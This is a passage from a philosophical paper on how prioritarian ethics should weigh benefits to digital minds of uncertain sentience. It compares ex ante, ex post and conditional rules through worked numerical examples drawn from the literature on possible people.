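How much priority a flourishing digital mind gains under the ex ante rule depends on g. One convenient family of functions has g′(w) = w^(−γ) for positive w, where γ (gamma) sets the strength of the priority for the worse off. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, calls γ the Atkinson-prioritarian priority parameter. When γ is 0, the worse off get no priority, as in utilitarianism. When γ is 0.5, g is the square root of w multiplied by a constant; when γ is 1, it is the logarithm of w; and when γ is 2, it is −1/w. Someone with half another person's welfare has about 1.4 times the weight if γ is 0.5, twice the weight if it is 1, and four times the weight if it is 2.

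Suppose a digital mind has welfare w if it is sentient, and a human certainly has welfare w. The human's weight is w^(−γ). The digital mind's ex post weight is p·w^(−γ), which is p times the human's. Its ex ante weight is p·(pw)^(−γ), which is p^(1−γ) times the human's. The table shows both ratios for an illustrative credence of 0.1.

| γ | Ex ante weight, relative to the human | Ex post weight, relative to the human |
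|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 |

The ex post ratio is the same in every row because the digital mind can benefit only if it is sentient, and in that case it is as well off as the human. Priority for the worse off therefore favours neither, leaving only the discount for uncertainty about the digital mind's sentience.

On the ex ante rule, the discount for doubt vanishes when γ is 1, because a person's weight is then inversely proportional to her expected welfare. A credence of 0.1 makes the digital mind's expected welfare a tenth of what its welfare would be if it were sentient. This multiplies its weight by ten, which cancels the tenfold discount. Equivalently, the rule then uses the logarithm of expected welfare, and the change in a logarithm depends only on the percentage change in welfare. Adding 1 unit to a welfare of 100 is a 1 per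 cent increase, and so is adding 0.1 to 10, the same figures multiplied by 0.1. When γ is 2, the lower expected welfare multiplies the weight by a hundred, so even after the tenfold discount the digital mind has ten times the human's priority.

Adler and colleagues find the same threshold when they ask whether saving the rich counts for more than saving the poor. With v at zero, the ex ante value of a small reduction in risk is the same for both if g is the logarithm, and lower for the rich if g is more concave. This is again because expected welfare is probability times utility, so the same proportional change in either one changes the logarithm of expected welfare by the same amount.

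A γ of 1 does not give extreme priority to the worse off. In Parfit's example of the two children, a prioritarian who uses this family of functions needs a γ of almost 1.9 to rank the city above the suburb. At a credence of 0.1, an ex ante prioritarian with that γ gives a digital mind between seven and eight times the priority of an equally well-off human.

On the ex ante rule, the digital mind can have priority even if it would be much better off than the human. Suppose the human's welfare is 100 and γ is 2. The digital mind then has priority if its welfare, if it is sentient, would be below about 316 on the ex ante rule or below about 32 on the ex post rule. With the square root, these thresholds are 10 and 1, so the digital mind has to be much worse off than the human to have priority on either rule.

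The size of the discount matters more when there are many digital minds. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss the possibility that the interests of near-future AI systems, individually or together, outweigh human interests. At a credence of 0.1, ten digital minds at the human's level match one human on the ex post rule, whatever γ is. On the ex ante rule, about three match one human with the square root, one does with the logarithm, and with a γ of 2 a single digital mind matches ten humans.

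Under the ex ante rule, stronger evidence that a flourishing system is sentient can, oddly, reduce its priority. If people raise their credence in the system's sentience from 0.01 to 0.1, its ex post weight rises tenfold. Its ex ante weight stays the same if γ is 1, and falls from a hundred times the human's weight to ten times if γ is 2.

This is hard to accept because someone who knew the truth about the system would give it the same weight as the equally well-off human if it was sentient, and no weight if it wasn't. The ex post figure of 0.1 is an average of those two weights, but the ex ante figure of 10 is higher than either. Adler prefers the ex post rule partly because he thinks one should act as one knows a fully informed adviser would. An ex ante prioritarian could avoid the result by replacing pw with the welfare the system can expect if it is sentient, but that changes the rule.

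The power functions also behave strangely near zero. The logarithm and steeper functions have no finite value at zero, so Adler and colleagues exclude them from the ex post rule when v is zero. For the same reason, the ex post figures for a γ of 1 or 2 make sense only if the state in which the digital mind is not sentient adds nothing to the total, instead of adding g(0). The slope of these functions also grows without limit near zero. With a γ of 2, a system with a one in a million chance of being sentient would have a million times the priority of an equally well-off human.

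This runaway effect disappears if g is changed slightly to −1/(1 + w), which has a slope of 1 at zero. For a human and a digital mind both at a welfare of 99, the digital mind's ex ante weight is about 8 times the human's at a credence of 0.1 and about 25 times at 0.01. At still lower credences the weight falls, and at 0.0001 it is slightly below the human's. If both are at a welfare of 1, the digital mind never has more priority than the human. The extreme figures for tiny credences therefore depend on the original function's infinite slope at zero, but the reversal can happen without it.

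### Digital minds that would be suffering

The function g(w) = 1 − e^(−w) is suitable for negative welfare. It has the same shape as the function used earlier for the torture example, but its unit of welfare is ten times as large. Its slope is e^(−w), so a human at welfare 0 has a weight of 1. The table gives the weights of digital minds that would be suffering, neutral or flourishing if sentient.

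| Welfare if sentient | Weight if certainly sentient | Ex post weight, p = 0.1 | Ex ante weight, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20.09 | 2.01 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.074 |

Suppose someone can give a small benefit of the same size either to the human at 0 or to the digital mind, which would be at −3 if sentient. The ex post rule favours the digital mind by two to one. At −3, it would have twenty times the human's priority, which is then divided by ten because the chance that it is sentient is only one in ten. The ex ante rule favours the human by more than seven to one. It uses the digital mind's expected welfare of −0.3, which is close enough to neutral that the digital mind gets only slightly more priority than the human before the same tenfold discount.

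In this choice, the ex post rule favours the digital mind once the credence in its sentience is above about 5 per cent, while the ex ante rule does so only above about 35 per cent. If the credence stays at 10 per cent, the digital mind's possible suffering has to reach about −2.3 to match the human's priority on the ex post rule. It has to reach about −23 on the ex ante rule, which bases priority on expected wellbeing and so counts only a tenth of that suffering.

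Neither rule gives the flourishing system, the digital mind at 3, much priority compared with the human, who is worse off. But its weight is about fifteen times higher under the ex ante rule than under the ex post rule, while the suffering system's weight is lower. This brings their ex ante weights close together, at 0.074 for the flourishing system and 0.13 for the suffering one. An ex ante prioritarian would therefore rather give two small units of benefit to the flourishing system than one to the suffering system. Under the ex post rule, the flourishing system would have to receive about 400 units to outweigh one for the suffering system.

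As the credence p falls, a system's expected welfare pw approaches zero, whatever its welfare w would be if it were sentient. Because the slope of g at zero is finite here, the ex ante weights of all doubtful systems converge on p·g′(0). An ex ante prioritarian choosing only among systems that are very unlikely to be sentient will therefore behave almost like a utilitarian, and give little extra help to those that would be suffering if sentient.

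Illness is a better parallel than death because the benefit comes in the worse of the two states. In *Prevention, Treatment, and Palliative Care*, Hammitt (2022) models a person who may fall ill and calculates the value of making the illness less severe. If the illness is never fatal, this value is proportional to p·g′(utility when ill) on the ex post rule and to p·g′(expected utility) on the ex ante rule, where p is now the probability of illness.

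Suppose a patient has a 0.1 probability of falling ill. Her welfare will be 25 if she does and 100 otherwise, so her expected welfare is 92.5. The ex ante rule bases her priority on this expected welfare, while the ex post rule bases it on her welfare when she is ill. If g is the square root, relieving the illness therefore counts for almost twice as much on the ex post rule.

The ex ante rule is easier to defend in the patient's case. She has a 90 per cent chance of good health, so her prospects are much better than her condition would be if she fell ill. The digital mind at −3 has no comparable chance of a good outcome. Its expected welfare is close to zero only because it may not be sentient.

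Hammitt also compares different ways of helping the same patient. The ex ante rule multiplies every small benefit to her by the same factor, g′ at her expected utility, so it ranks her treatments as a utilitarian would. The ex post rule can rank them differently because it gives more weight to benefits she receives when she is badly off.

The same is true when people do not know how a digital mind would feel. Suppose the credence in its sentience is 0.1 and, if it is sentient, its welfare is equally likely to be −3 or 3. Its expected welfare is then 0. A developer can make a small change that would ease its suffering if it is at −3, or one that would increase its happiness by the same amount if it is at 3. On the ex ante rule, both changes have a weight of 0.05, so the developer has no reason to prefer either. On the ex post rule, easing the suffering has a weight of about 1 and increasing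 the happiness has a weight of about 0.0025. Easing the suffering is therefore about as valuable as giving the same small benefit to a human who is certainly at 0.

### Large benefits

The weights are slopes, so they are accurate only for small benefits. A large benefit moves its recipient up the curve, so its later units count for less than the first. The exact gain from a benefit of size B is p·[g(w + B) − g(w)] on the ex post rule and g(pw + pB) − g(pw) on the ex ante rule.

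Suppose someone can raise either a digital mind's wellbeing from 1 to 100 or a human's from 1 to 2, the credence that the digital mind is sentient is 0.1, and g is the square root. Multiplying the digital mind's initial weight by the 99-point increase gives about 4.95 on the ex post rule and 15.7 on the ex ante rule. The exact gains in weighted value are 0.9 and 2.85, so this method overstates both by a factor of about 5.5. The human's gain is about 0.41, so the digital mind still comes first on both rules, but by much less than the estimates based on initial weights.

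For the power functions, the ratios in the first table also hold for large benefits, provided that the human and the digital mind start at the same positive level and receive equal benefits. For the exponential function, the ex post ratios hold for equal benefits of any size, but the ex ante ratios change with the size of the benefit. Suppose the same benefit can go either to the human at 0 or to the digital mind at −3. On the ex ante rule, the digital mind's gain counts 0.13 times as much as the human's if the benefit is tiny, and 0.37 times as much if it is 3 units. If the benefit is more than about 13.5 units, the digital mind takes priority.

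This happens because each unit given to the digital mind raises its expected welfare by only 0.1. The human quickly becomes so well off that further units add little moral value, while the digital mind's expected welfare rises a tenth as fast, so it keeps its priority for longer. The same effect helps the digital mind at 3, whose ex ante gain starts at 0.074 times the human's and approaches 0.74 times as the benefit grows, but never overtakes it.

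## Does a system that is not sentient have zero welfare, or no welfare level at all?

An ex post prioritarian deciding where a benefit should go can usually leave this question open, but an ex ante prioritarian cannot. On the zero reading, a system that is not sentient is a member of the population with a welfare of 0, while on the no-level reading it is not a member of the population. The calculations so far have mostly used the zero reading because it is convenient. The no-level reading fits better with the idea that sentience is what makes something a subject of welfare, and it suggests a rule that is partly ex ante and partly ex post.

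### What depends on the answer

Under the ex post rule, the digital mind contributes p·g(w) + (1 − p)·g(0) to the total on the zero reading. On the no-level reading it contributes p·g(w), because if it is not sentient there is nobody to count. The two differ by (1 − p)·g(0), which a benefit to the system does not change. As long as g(0) is finite, this term cancels when we compare the options, so the weight on a small benefit is p·g′(w) on both readings.

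The ex ante rule uses the system's expected welfare, which is pw on the zero reading. On the no-level reading, the system has no welfare level if it is not sentient, so we can average only over the states in which it is sentient, and the result is w. Once we discount for the chance that the system is not sentient, the weight on a small benefit is p·g′(w), as under the ex post rule, instead of the p·g′(pw) of the zero reading. The ex ante rule therefore gives more priority than the ex post rule to flourishing digital minds, and less to suffering ones, only if we count non-sentience as zero welfare.

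The zero reading fails for some functions. The logarithm and steeper power functions have no finite value at 0, so a system with any chance of not being sentient adds minus infinity to the ex post total. The total then stays at minus infinity whatever anyone does for the system or for any human, and the rule cannot rank the options. The ex ante rule can handle a system that might be sentient if w is positive, because pw is then above 0, but it fails in the same way if a pocket calculator, which is certain to be at 0, is included. Ignoring the infinite term because it is the same under every option would mean ignoring a system whenever it is not sentient, which amounts to adopting the no-level reading.

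Counting calculators at zero is also a problem for the equally distributed equivalent rule, even with the square root. A population of one human at 64 has an equivalent of 64. If nine calculators join at 0, the equivalent falls to 0.64, though nobody is worse off. A defender of the zero reading needs a reason to exclude calculators but include digital minds. The obvious reason to exclude calculators is that they are not sentient, but this also excludes a digital mind in the state in which it is not sentient.

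### A rule that averages only over sentient states

The no-level reading suggests what we can call the conditional rule. It starts from an individual's conditional expected welfare, c, which is the welfare the individual can expect on the supposition that it is sentient. We apply g to this figure, multiply by the credence that the individual is sentient, and add up:

p₁·g(c₁) + … + pₙ·g(cₙ)

When we know how well off a digital mind would be if it were sentient, c equals w and the system contributes p·g(w), as it does under the ex post rule on the no-level reading. When we know that a being is sentient, as we do with humans, but not how it will fare, p is 1 and it contributes g(E[w]), as it does under the ex ante rule. The conditional rule therefore treats uncertainty about sentience ex post and uncertainty about a sentient being's welfare ex ante.

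All three rules give different weights when both the system's sentience and its welfare level are uncertain. Suppose the credence that a system is sentient is 0.5 and that, if it is, its welfare is equally likely to be 36 or 100. Its expected welfare conditional on sentience is then 68. The table uses the square root, and the weights are for a small benefit that the system will enjoy if it is sentient, at either welfare level.

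| Rule | Contribution to the total | Priority weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, zero reading | √34 ≈ 5.83 | 0.043 |
| Conditional | 0.5 × √68 ≈ 4.12 | 0.030 |
| Ex post | 0.5 × (6 + 10)/2 = 4 | 0.033 |

The ex post weight is a little higher than the conditional one because the ex post rule gives extra priority to the system in the state where its welfare is 36.

Under the conditional rule, evidence that a system is sentient can't reduce its priority unless the evidence also changes how well off we expect it to be. A digital mind that would be at −3 if sentient keeps the high priority it has under the ex post rule. But if it is equally likely to be at −3 or 3 if sentient, the conditional rule, like the ex ante rule, gives no more weight to easing its possible suffering than to adding to its possible happiness.

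### Possible people

No published work seems to state the conditional rule for cases where sentience is uncertain. The closest source is a debate about people who may or may not come into existence. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016) imagine a couple who will have one child, equally likely to be a girl, Ann, or a boy, Bob. A stranger can help the couple move to one of two places. In the first, the child would have a welfare of 60, whether it is Ann or Bob. In the second, Ann would have 40 and Bob would have 80.

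The expected total is the same, so a utilitarian is indifferent. There is also no inequality to object to, because only one of the children will exist. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey still think the stranger should choose 60 for whoever is born, since raising Ann from 40 to 60 matters more than raising Bob from 60 to 80.

To turn this judgement into a theory, they need to decide how to treat states in which a person never exists. They first consider assigning the person a welfare of 0 in those states, which is the zero reading applied to people. They think this is coherent, because someone with a good life can rationally prefer it to never having existed. But they reject the zero reading because of its implications when a choice affects who will exist.

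In their example, either Jane or Kathy will exist, and someone can choose the probability of each. Kathy's welfare would be 70, and Jane's would be 70 or slightly more. If Jane would be better off, it seems best to make sure that she exists. But someone who counts non-existence as 0 and gives priority to low expected welfare will want to give Kathy a chance. If Jane's welfare would be 71, then under the ex ante rule with the square root, certain existence for Jane scores 8.43 and an even chance for each scores 11.87. Even if Jane's welfare would be 700, the rule requires giving Kathy a one in eleven chance. Under this rule, an engineer who could make only one of two machines sentient would have to hold a similar lottery.

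Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey explain the mistake by noting that only people who exist at some time can be wronged. If Jane exists, Kathy does not, so Kathy cannot complain that she had no chance. They conclude that we should consider only the people who exist in an outcome, and care about both how well their lives go and their expected welfare conditional on existing.

They combine the two into one measure, w + φ(c), where φ is a concave function, and distribute that measure in an egalitarian way. They reject prioritarianism partly because they would give up more welfare to raise the worse off when both people exist than when only one of them will. Suppose the choice is between giving one person 40 and another 80, and giving each the same level, slightly below 60. A prioritarian who uses the square root will give up about 1.7 units per person for equality, whether both people will exist or only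 one of them will.

The conditional rule's formula is, in effect, part of a later theory that Voorhoeve presents in *Equality for Prospective People* (2021). Voorhoeve calculates a person's conditional expected welfare by multiplying their welfare in each state in which they exist by that state's probability, adding up the results, and dividing by the total probability of those states. One part of the theory then applies a concave function to this figure, multiplies by the person's probability of existing, and adds up over everyone who might exist. It multiplies by the probability of existing because inequality between two possible children matters less if one of them is very unlikely to be born. Voorhoeve does not propose the conditional rule itself, since the full theory is egalitarian, has a separate term for how lives actually go, and divides by the number of people who will exist.

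One of Voorhoeve's cases fits digital minds closely. There is a one-third chance that Fred will be born and a two-thirds chance that George will be born instead. A treatment can give whoever is born a welfare of 60, or it can give 90 if Fred is born and 45 if George is. The expected total is 60 either way, and Voorhoeve thinks the first option is clearly right, because Fred has no claim to compensation for his low chance of existing.

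If we replace the children with two digital minds of rival designs, exactly one of which is sentient, then on the zero reading every ex ante prioritarian prefers 90 and 45 to 60 each, because this gives both systems an expected welfare of 30 instead of 20 and 40. The conditional rule favours 60 each. The ex ante rule in effect compensates the system less likely to be sentient for other people's doubts about it, which is no easier to defend than compensating Fred.

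### Nebel's objection and Voorhoeve's reply

Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, accepts the judgement about Ann and Bob but not the explanation for it. In his version, one option gives 49 to whichever of them exists, and the other is a gamble that gives Ann 0 if she exists and Bob 100 if he does. He takes φ to be the square root, so 49 for certain is worth 49 + 7 = 56. The gamble is worth 0 if Ann exists and 100 + 10 = 110 if Bob does, an average of 55, so it is worse. If both futures were Ann's, her conditional expected welfare would be 50 and the gamble would be better, at about 57.1. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey wanted gambling with one person's prospects to be treated differently from trading one person off against another. The conditional rule does this, valuing the certain option at 7 and the gamble at 5 when the futures belong to Ann and Bob, but at 7 and 7.07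 when both are Ann's.

Nebel then describes a doctor whose patient has a 0.55 probability of having a rare condition. Without intervention, the patient will have a child called Cat with a welfare of 1 if she has the condition, or a different child called Dan with a welfare of 81 if she doesn't. The doctor can instead intervene so that the child will be Cat in both cases, but the intervention does some harm, and Cat's welfare will be 0 if the patient has the condition and 80 if she doesn't.

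It seems obvious that the doctor should do nothing, since the child will then be better off whether or not the patient has the condition. But the intervention raises Cat's conditional expected welfare from 1 to 36, and this gives it the higher score:

- Doing nothing: 0.55 × (1 + 1) + 0.45 × (81 + 9) = 41.6.
- Intervening: 0.55 × (0 + 6) + 0.45 × (80 + 6) = 42.

The conditional rule also favours intervening, by 6 to 4.6, so it can violate state dominance when a choice affects who the subjects are.

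Nebel adds a twin, Eve, whose life the doctor cannot affect. Eve's conditional expected welfare differs from Cat's and from Dan's, so her presence can give an egalitarian a further reason to intervene, even though intervening makes the twins' lives unequal when they would otherwise have been equal. The conditional rule avoids this extension of the objection because it is separable, so Eve's presence does not change how it ranks the doctor's options.

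Voorhoeve replies that the value of an outcome depends on the prospects people had as well as on how they end up. If Cat's life turns out badly, the outcome is less bad if she had a good chance of an excellent life. On this account, intervening can lead to the better outcome even when the patient has the condition, so choosing to intervene doesn't violate dominance. Voorhoeve instead gives up the principle that an outcome is better if the same people exist in it and all of them have higher welfare.

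In support, Voorhoeve imagines two patients who both need the only available kidney. Holding a lottery would take time, and both would be in pain while they waited. Even if the kidney goes to the patient who would have received it anyway, and both have suffered more, the outcome is better in one respect because each had a fair chance. But both kidney patients exist, and one will get the kidney while the other goes without, whereas Cat and Dan never both exist. Nebel had also argued that unrealised chances do not make a person's situation better. If you learned that someone had been buying you lottery tickets that never won, you would not conclude that your life had gone better than you thought. Voorhoeve can answer that the tickets affect how fairly you were treated, not your welfare, but it's hard to see how doing nothing would treat Cat unfairly.

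### Complaints from digital minds

Nebel's own theory, person-affecting prioritarianism, has three parts:

- A person has a complaint against a choice if she would have fared better under an alternative and the choice did not maximise her expected welfare conditional on her existence.
- Her complaint is stronger the more she loses and the worse off she is.
- We should choose the option that gives rise to the weakest complaints, after discounting each by the probability that it will arise. If there are no complaints, we should choose what is impartially best.

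In the doctor's case, nobody can complain if the doctor does nothing. Cat, if she exists, is better off than she would have been after the intervention, and Dan, if he exists, would not otherwise have existed. With no complaints to consider, the doctor should choose the option with more expected welfare, which is to do nothing.

The theory applies neatly to a choice between a human and a digital mind. Suppose the human's welfare is 25, the digital mind's would be 1 if it is sentient, and someone can give 24 units to either. If the human gets the benefit, the digital mind has a complaint only if it is sentient, so we multiply the complaint's strength by p. If the digital mind gets it, the human certainly has a complaint. Nebel does not give a formula for the strength of complaints, but a prioritarian could measure it by how much the benefit would have raised the square root of the person's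 welfare. The digital mind's complaint, before we multiply by p, then has strength √25 − √1 = 4, and the human's has strength √49 − √25 = 2. The digital mind should get the benefit if 4p is greater than 2, which means p is above one half.

The ex post and conditional rules have the same threshold in this case. On the zero reading, the ex ante rule favours the digital mind once p is above one quarter. Nebel's theory gives a reason to prefer the higher threshold that the other two rules share. On that theory, a machine that isn't sentient has no complaint to weigh, and a sentient machine's complaint is assessed from its actual welfare level.

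Voorhoeve raises two problems for Nebel. Suppose one treatment leads to a welfare of 90 if Dylan is born and 30 if Ed is, while another leads to just under 60 for whichever child is born. Suppose also that in each state of the world, the choice of treatment determines which child is born. Then neither child could have been better off, so neither has a complaint, and Nebel's theory favours the first treatment. Voorhoeve thinks someone could still object on Ed's behalf that all the benefits were set aside for Dylan.

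The theory also seems to produce inconsistent rankings. If the treatment did not affect which child was born, Ed would have a complaint, and just under 60 for each would be the better choice. Yet the two ways of giving each child just under 60 are equally good when compared with each other. Both problems depend on choices that determine who will exist, so they do not arise when someone gives a benefit to a machine whose sentience the benefit cannot affect.

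### Is a machine like a possible person?

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey reject the zero reading because, if Kathy is never born, nobody is there to be wronged. This is just as true of a machine without interests, although the zero reading may look more natural for the machine because, unlike Kathy, it exists and people can name it and talk to it. They also define a welfare of 0 as the level at which a person would be indifferent, for her own sake, between living her life and never existing, and a machine that is never sentient has no life to compare with never existing.

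Sentience may also not be a matter of chance. Whether Ann or Bob is born could depend on chance, but a program's design may determine whether it is sentient when run on given hardware, in which case only our knowledge is uncertain. This difference matters less than it seems to, because the work on possible people already uses probabilities that reflect the available evidence. In one of Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's examples, people do not know whether the climate will warm by two degrees or three, and the amount of warming determines who will be born.

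The difference matters more for Voorhoeve's reply to Nebel. A sentient system that ends up suffering may find some consolation in having had a good chance of flourishing. But if a system is not sentient, our uncertainty did not give it a chance of being sentient, and it would make no sense to console it. So the reply might support taking an ex ante view of how a sentient system will fare, but not of whether a system is sentient. The conditional rule makes the same distinction.

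A more serious difference is that we do not know how many subjects there are. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey limit their theory to cases in which a fixed number of people will exist, and Voorhoeve (2021) keeps that limit. The theory covers the two rival designs of which exactly one is sentient, but not a human and a digital mind that may or may not be sentient, because there are two subjects if the digital mind is sentient and one if it isn't.

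Using the conditional rule in that case means adding up g(w) over subjects without dividing by their number, which is a substantive choice. Suppose an ex post prioritarian instead ranks outcomes by the average of g(w) over all subjects. If a human and a digital mind are equally well off and p is 0.25, the digital mind's weight is then a seventh of the human's, rather than the quarter that adding up gives. This is because the digital mind can benefit only when there are two subjects to average over, while the human will probably be the only subject. It is odd for a human's claim to grow because others may not be sentient, so adding up seems the better choice, but the work on fixed numbers of subjects does not establish this.

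### Making a system sentient

Giving a digital mind a benefit does not change which subjects exist in any given state, but an upgrade that might make a system sentient can add a subject. Parfit thought that prioritarianism could not be applied when different people would exist in different outcomes, and that such cases need other principles. Brown (2007) argues in *Prioritarianism for variable populations* that the simplest form of the view is untenable in such cases, though he thinks revised forms are more promising.

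One difficulty with the no-level reading is that, for some choices of g, creating a happy being makes things worse. An upgrade that makes a system sentient with a welfare of 100 adds g(100) to the total. If g is the square root, this is 10, an improvement. If g(w) is −1/w, it is −0.01, so the upgrade makes things worse, as would creating any other happy being. Adding a large enough constant to g would make the upgrade an improvement, although the constant makes no difference to any choice in which the subjects stay the same.

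We can solve this problem with a critical level, k, the level of welfare at which adding a subject makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Each subject then contributes g(w) − g(k), a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Adler (2009), in *Future Generations*. Any constant added to g cancels. If g(w) = −1/w and k = 10, the system at 100 adds 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, so the upgrade is an improvement. In the conditional rule, the digital mind's contribution becomes p·[g(c) − g(k)]. The critical level cancels when we compare benefits to a system that do not affect whether it is sentient, so we can set priorities between humans and digital minds without choosing a critical level.

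If g(0) is finite and the critical level is 0, the ex post rule gives the same results on both readings. Making a machine sentient with welfare w then counts for g(w) − g(0), as much as raising an existing subject from 0 to w. The zero reading is therefore less neutral than it looks, because it amounts to assuming a critical level of 0.

That assumption strongly favours creating new subjects. In *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, Holtug points out that prioritarianism then seems to imply that creating a person at a given positive level is better than giving the same number of units to someone who already has positive welfare. If value is the square root of welfare, making a machine sentient at level 9 adds 3 to the total, while giving nine units to a human at 16 adds only 1. A critical level of 4 makes the two equally good, and a higher one favours giving the units to the human.

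A critical level of 0 also favours spreading welfare thinly over many subjects. With the square root, eleven subjects at 1 score 11 and a single subject at 100 scores 10, although the eleven have only 11% as much welfare in total. Francis (2022) argues that prioritarianism does not directly imply that such a spread can be better, but that prioritarians are implicitly committed to further principles that lead to this conclusion. If digital minds are easy to copy, someone may face this choice. With a critical level of 1, subjects at 1 add nothing, however many there are.

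But a positive critical level counts the creation of lives that are worth living but fall below it as a loss. With the function used for the torture example, g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/10), and a critical level of 5, making a system sentient at welfare level 1 subtracts about 0.30 from the total, and making one sentient at −10 subtracts about 2.11. Creating eight subjects with mildly good lives would therefore be worse than creating one as badly off as the torture victim. Prioritarians could avoid critical levels by counting only subjects who will exist whatever we choose, but then a system that an upgrade would make sentient and miserable would not count at all. Nebel's theory has a similar gap, since a system left without sentience can never have a complaint. A system made sentient and miserable would have one only if Nebel added a separate objection to creating lives not worth living, which he suggests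 some may want to do.

The ex post and conditional rules can also disagree about whether to make a system sentient. Suppose an upgrade would certainly make a system sentient, with equal chances of a welfare level of 10 or −10. With the same function and a critical level of 0, the upgrade scores about −0.54 under the ex post rule, because the possible misery counts for more than possible happiness of the same size. It scores 0 under the conditional rule, because the system's conditional expected welfare is 0. An ex post prioritarian therefore has a reason not to install the upgrade, while a prioritarian who follows the conditional rule is indifferent.

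## Do the Pareto and dominance conflicts arise when only sentience is in doubt?

The ex post rule can satisfy both ex ante Pareto and state dominance when only sentience is in doubt. This requires that each individual has the same welfare level under a given policy in every state where it is sentient, and that the choice of policy does not affect who is sentient. The ex ante rule also satisfies Pareto under these conditions, but it can recommend a policy that has the worse outcome whether or not the digital mind is sentient.

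The ex post rule again conflicts with Pareto if we also don't know how well off the digital mind would be. If a human's welfare depends on whether the digital mind is sentient, no consistent prioritarian ranking satisfies both Pareto and dominance. No published work seems to cover these cases, so the results about sentience come from applying the definitions.

### One welfare level for each individual

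Suppose we have credence pᵢ that individual i is sentient, and that if sentient it would have welfare xᵢ under policy X and yᵢ under policy Y. On the zero reading, its expected welfare is pᵢxᵢ under X and pᵢyᵢ under Y. The policy does not change pᵢ, so X gives the individual higher expected welfare only if xᵢ is greater than yᵢ. If X gives higher expected welfare to everyone with some chance of being sentient, then whoever turns out to be sentient is better off under X. Because g is increasing, X has the higher prioritarian total in every state with at least one sentient individual. The ex post score of X exceeds that of Y by the sum of pᵢ[g(xᵢ) − g(yᵢ)], in which every term is positive.

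The proof also works on the no-level reading, where we compare xᵢ with yᵢ directly. It holds whether the digital minds are likely to be sentient together or separately. The result also holds for the equally distributed equivalent rule, since its score for a state rises whenever everyone in that state is better off.

Carlie and Dave's gamble violates the first condition. Carlie is sentient in both states, with a welfare level of 80 in one and 20 in the other, so her expected welfare can rise even if she loses a lot in one of them. This can't happen to a digital mind with only one possible welfare level, because it has no second sentient state in which it could lose welfare.

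The second condition also matters. Suppose one design is certain to be sentient with a welfare of 9, and another has an even chance of being sentient, with a welfare of 20 if it is. The human's welfare is 100 with the first design and 101 with the second. On the zero reading, the second design gives both the human and the machine higher expected welfare, but the first scores higher under the ex post rule with the square root, 13 to about 12.3.

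*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) uses two other restricted versions of Pareto for ordinary risk. One applies only to choices without risk, and the other only to choices in which everyone ends up equally well off in every state. The ex post rule satisfies the first but violates the second because it is averse to shared risk. Doubt about sentience falls outside both restrictions, since it is a kind of risk and can leave a human and a digital mind unequal. The ex post rule still respects Pareto when only sentience is in doubt, because no policy can move welfare into the state in which the machine is not sentient.

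### A policy that is worse either way

Suppose the credence that a digital mind is sentient is 0.1 and g(w) is −1/w. Policy X gives the human 10 and the digital mind, if sentient, 10. Policy Y gives the human 5 and the digital mind, if sentient, 20.

| Policy | Total if sentient | Total if not sentient | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.20 | −0.10 | −1.1 |
| Y | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.7 |

X has the better outcome in both states. If the digital mind is sentient, 10 each is better than 5 for the human and 20 for the digital mind. If it is not, the human is better off with 10. The ex ante rule nevertheless picks Y because it evaluates the digital mind at its expected welfare, which is 1 under X and 2 under Y, and so gives the increase from 10 to 20 the priority of a gain to someone severely deprived. The ex post and conditional rules, which agree whenever each individual has a single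 welfare level, both pick X, with a value of −0.11 for X and −0.205 for Y.

The table uses the no-level reading for the state in which the machine is not sentient, since −1/w has no finite value at 0, while the ex ante score uses the zero reading. The same conflict arises without this mixture, which a defender of the ex ante rule could object to. The function g(w) = 1 − e^(−w) is 0 at 0, so we can use the zero reading throughout. Suppose X gives the human 3 and the digital mind 4, Y gives them 2 and 8, and the credence is still 0.1. X has the higher total whether the digital mind is sentient (1.93 against 1.86) or not (0.95 against 0.86). The ex ante rule picks Y, by 1.42 to 1.28, while the ex post and conditional rules pick X, by 1.05 to 0.96.

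In the usual examples, an ex ante prioritarian can at least appeal to Pareto when violating dominance. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either help the far latitudes and hurt the low ones or do the reverse. The distribution of welfare will be much worse either way, but the change is harmless on the ex ante approach if nobody's expected welfare falls, and someone might defend that verdict on those grounds. Here, by contrast, the human certainly loses, going from 10 to 5 in the first case, and only the digital mind has higher expected welfare under Y. Pareto does not favour either policy, so an ex ante prioritarian cannot appeal to it to defend violating dominance.

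### How strong the priority has to be

The square root does not produce this result in a choice between one human and one digital mind. For functions with g′(w) = w^(−γ), the result requires γ above 1.

To see why, take any γ other than 1. Then g(pw) equals p^(1−γ) × g(w), so the ex ante total is g(h) + p^(1−γ) × g(w), where h is the human's welfare. The ex post total is g(h) + p × g(w). The ex ante rule therefore ranks policies as the ex post rule would if the credence were p^(1−γ). If g is the square root, the ex ante ranking at a credence of 0.25 matches the ex post ranking at 0.5, and the ex ante ranking at 0.01 matches the ex post ranking at 0.1.

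When γ is 1, the rule doesn't discount for doubt about sentience, so it ranks policies as if the digital mind were certainly sentient. When γ is 2, a credence of 0.1 has the effect that a credence of 10 would have, even though credences can't exceed 1.

If this inflated credence γ is at most 1, the ex ante score is a weighted average of the totals in the two states, plus a constant. A policy with the higher total in both states therefore has the higher score, so the rule respects dominance. If γ is above 1, there is always a case where the rule violates dominance. One example is a policy that gives the digital mind a gain in g slightly smaller than the human's loss, so that the outcome is slightly worse even if the digital mind is sentient. The ex ante rule multiplies the gain by γ, so it still favors the policy if the gain and the loss are close enough.

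Other functions can be tested by comparing priority weights. Suppose Y takes a little welfare from the human and gives a small benefit to a digital mind at welfare level w. If the digital mind is not sentient, Y is worse because the human loses welfare. If it is sentient, Y is still worse as long as the human's loss outweighs the benefit weighted by g′(w). But the ex ante rule weights the benefit by p·g′(pw). It can therefore violate dominance if p·g′(pw) is greater than g′(w), meaning that the digital mind has more priority while its sentience is in doubt than it would if its sentience were certain.

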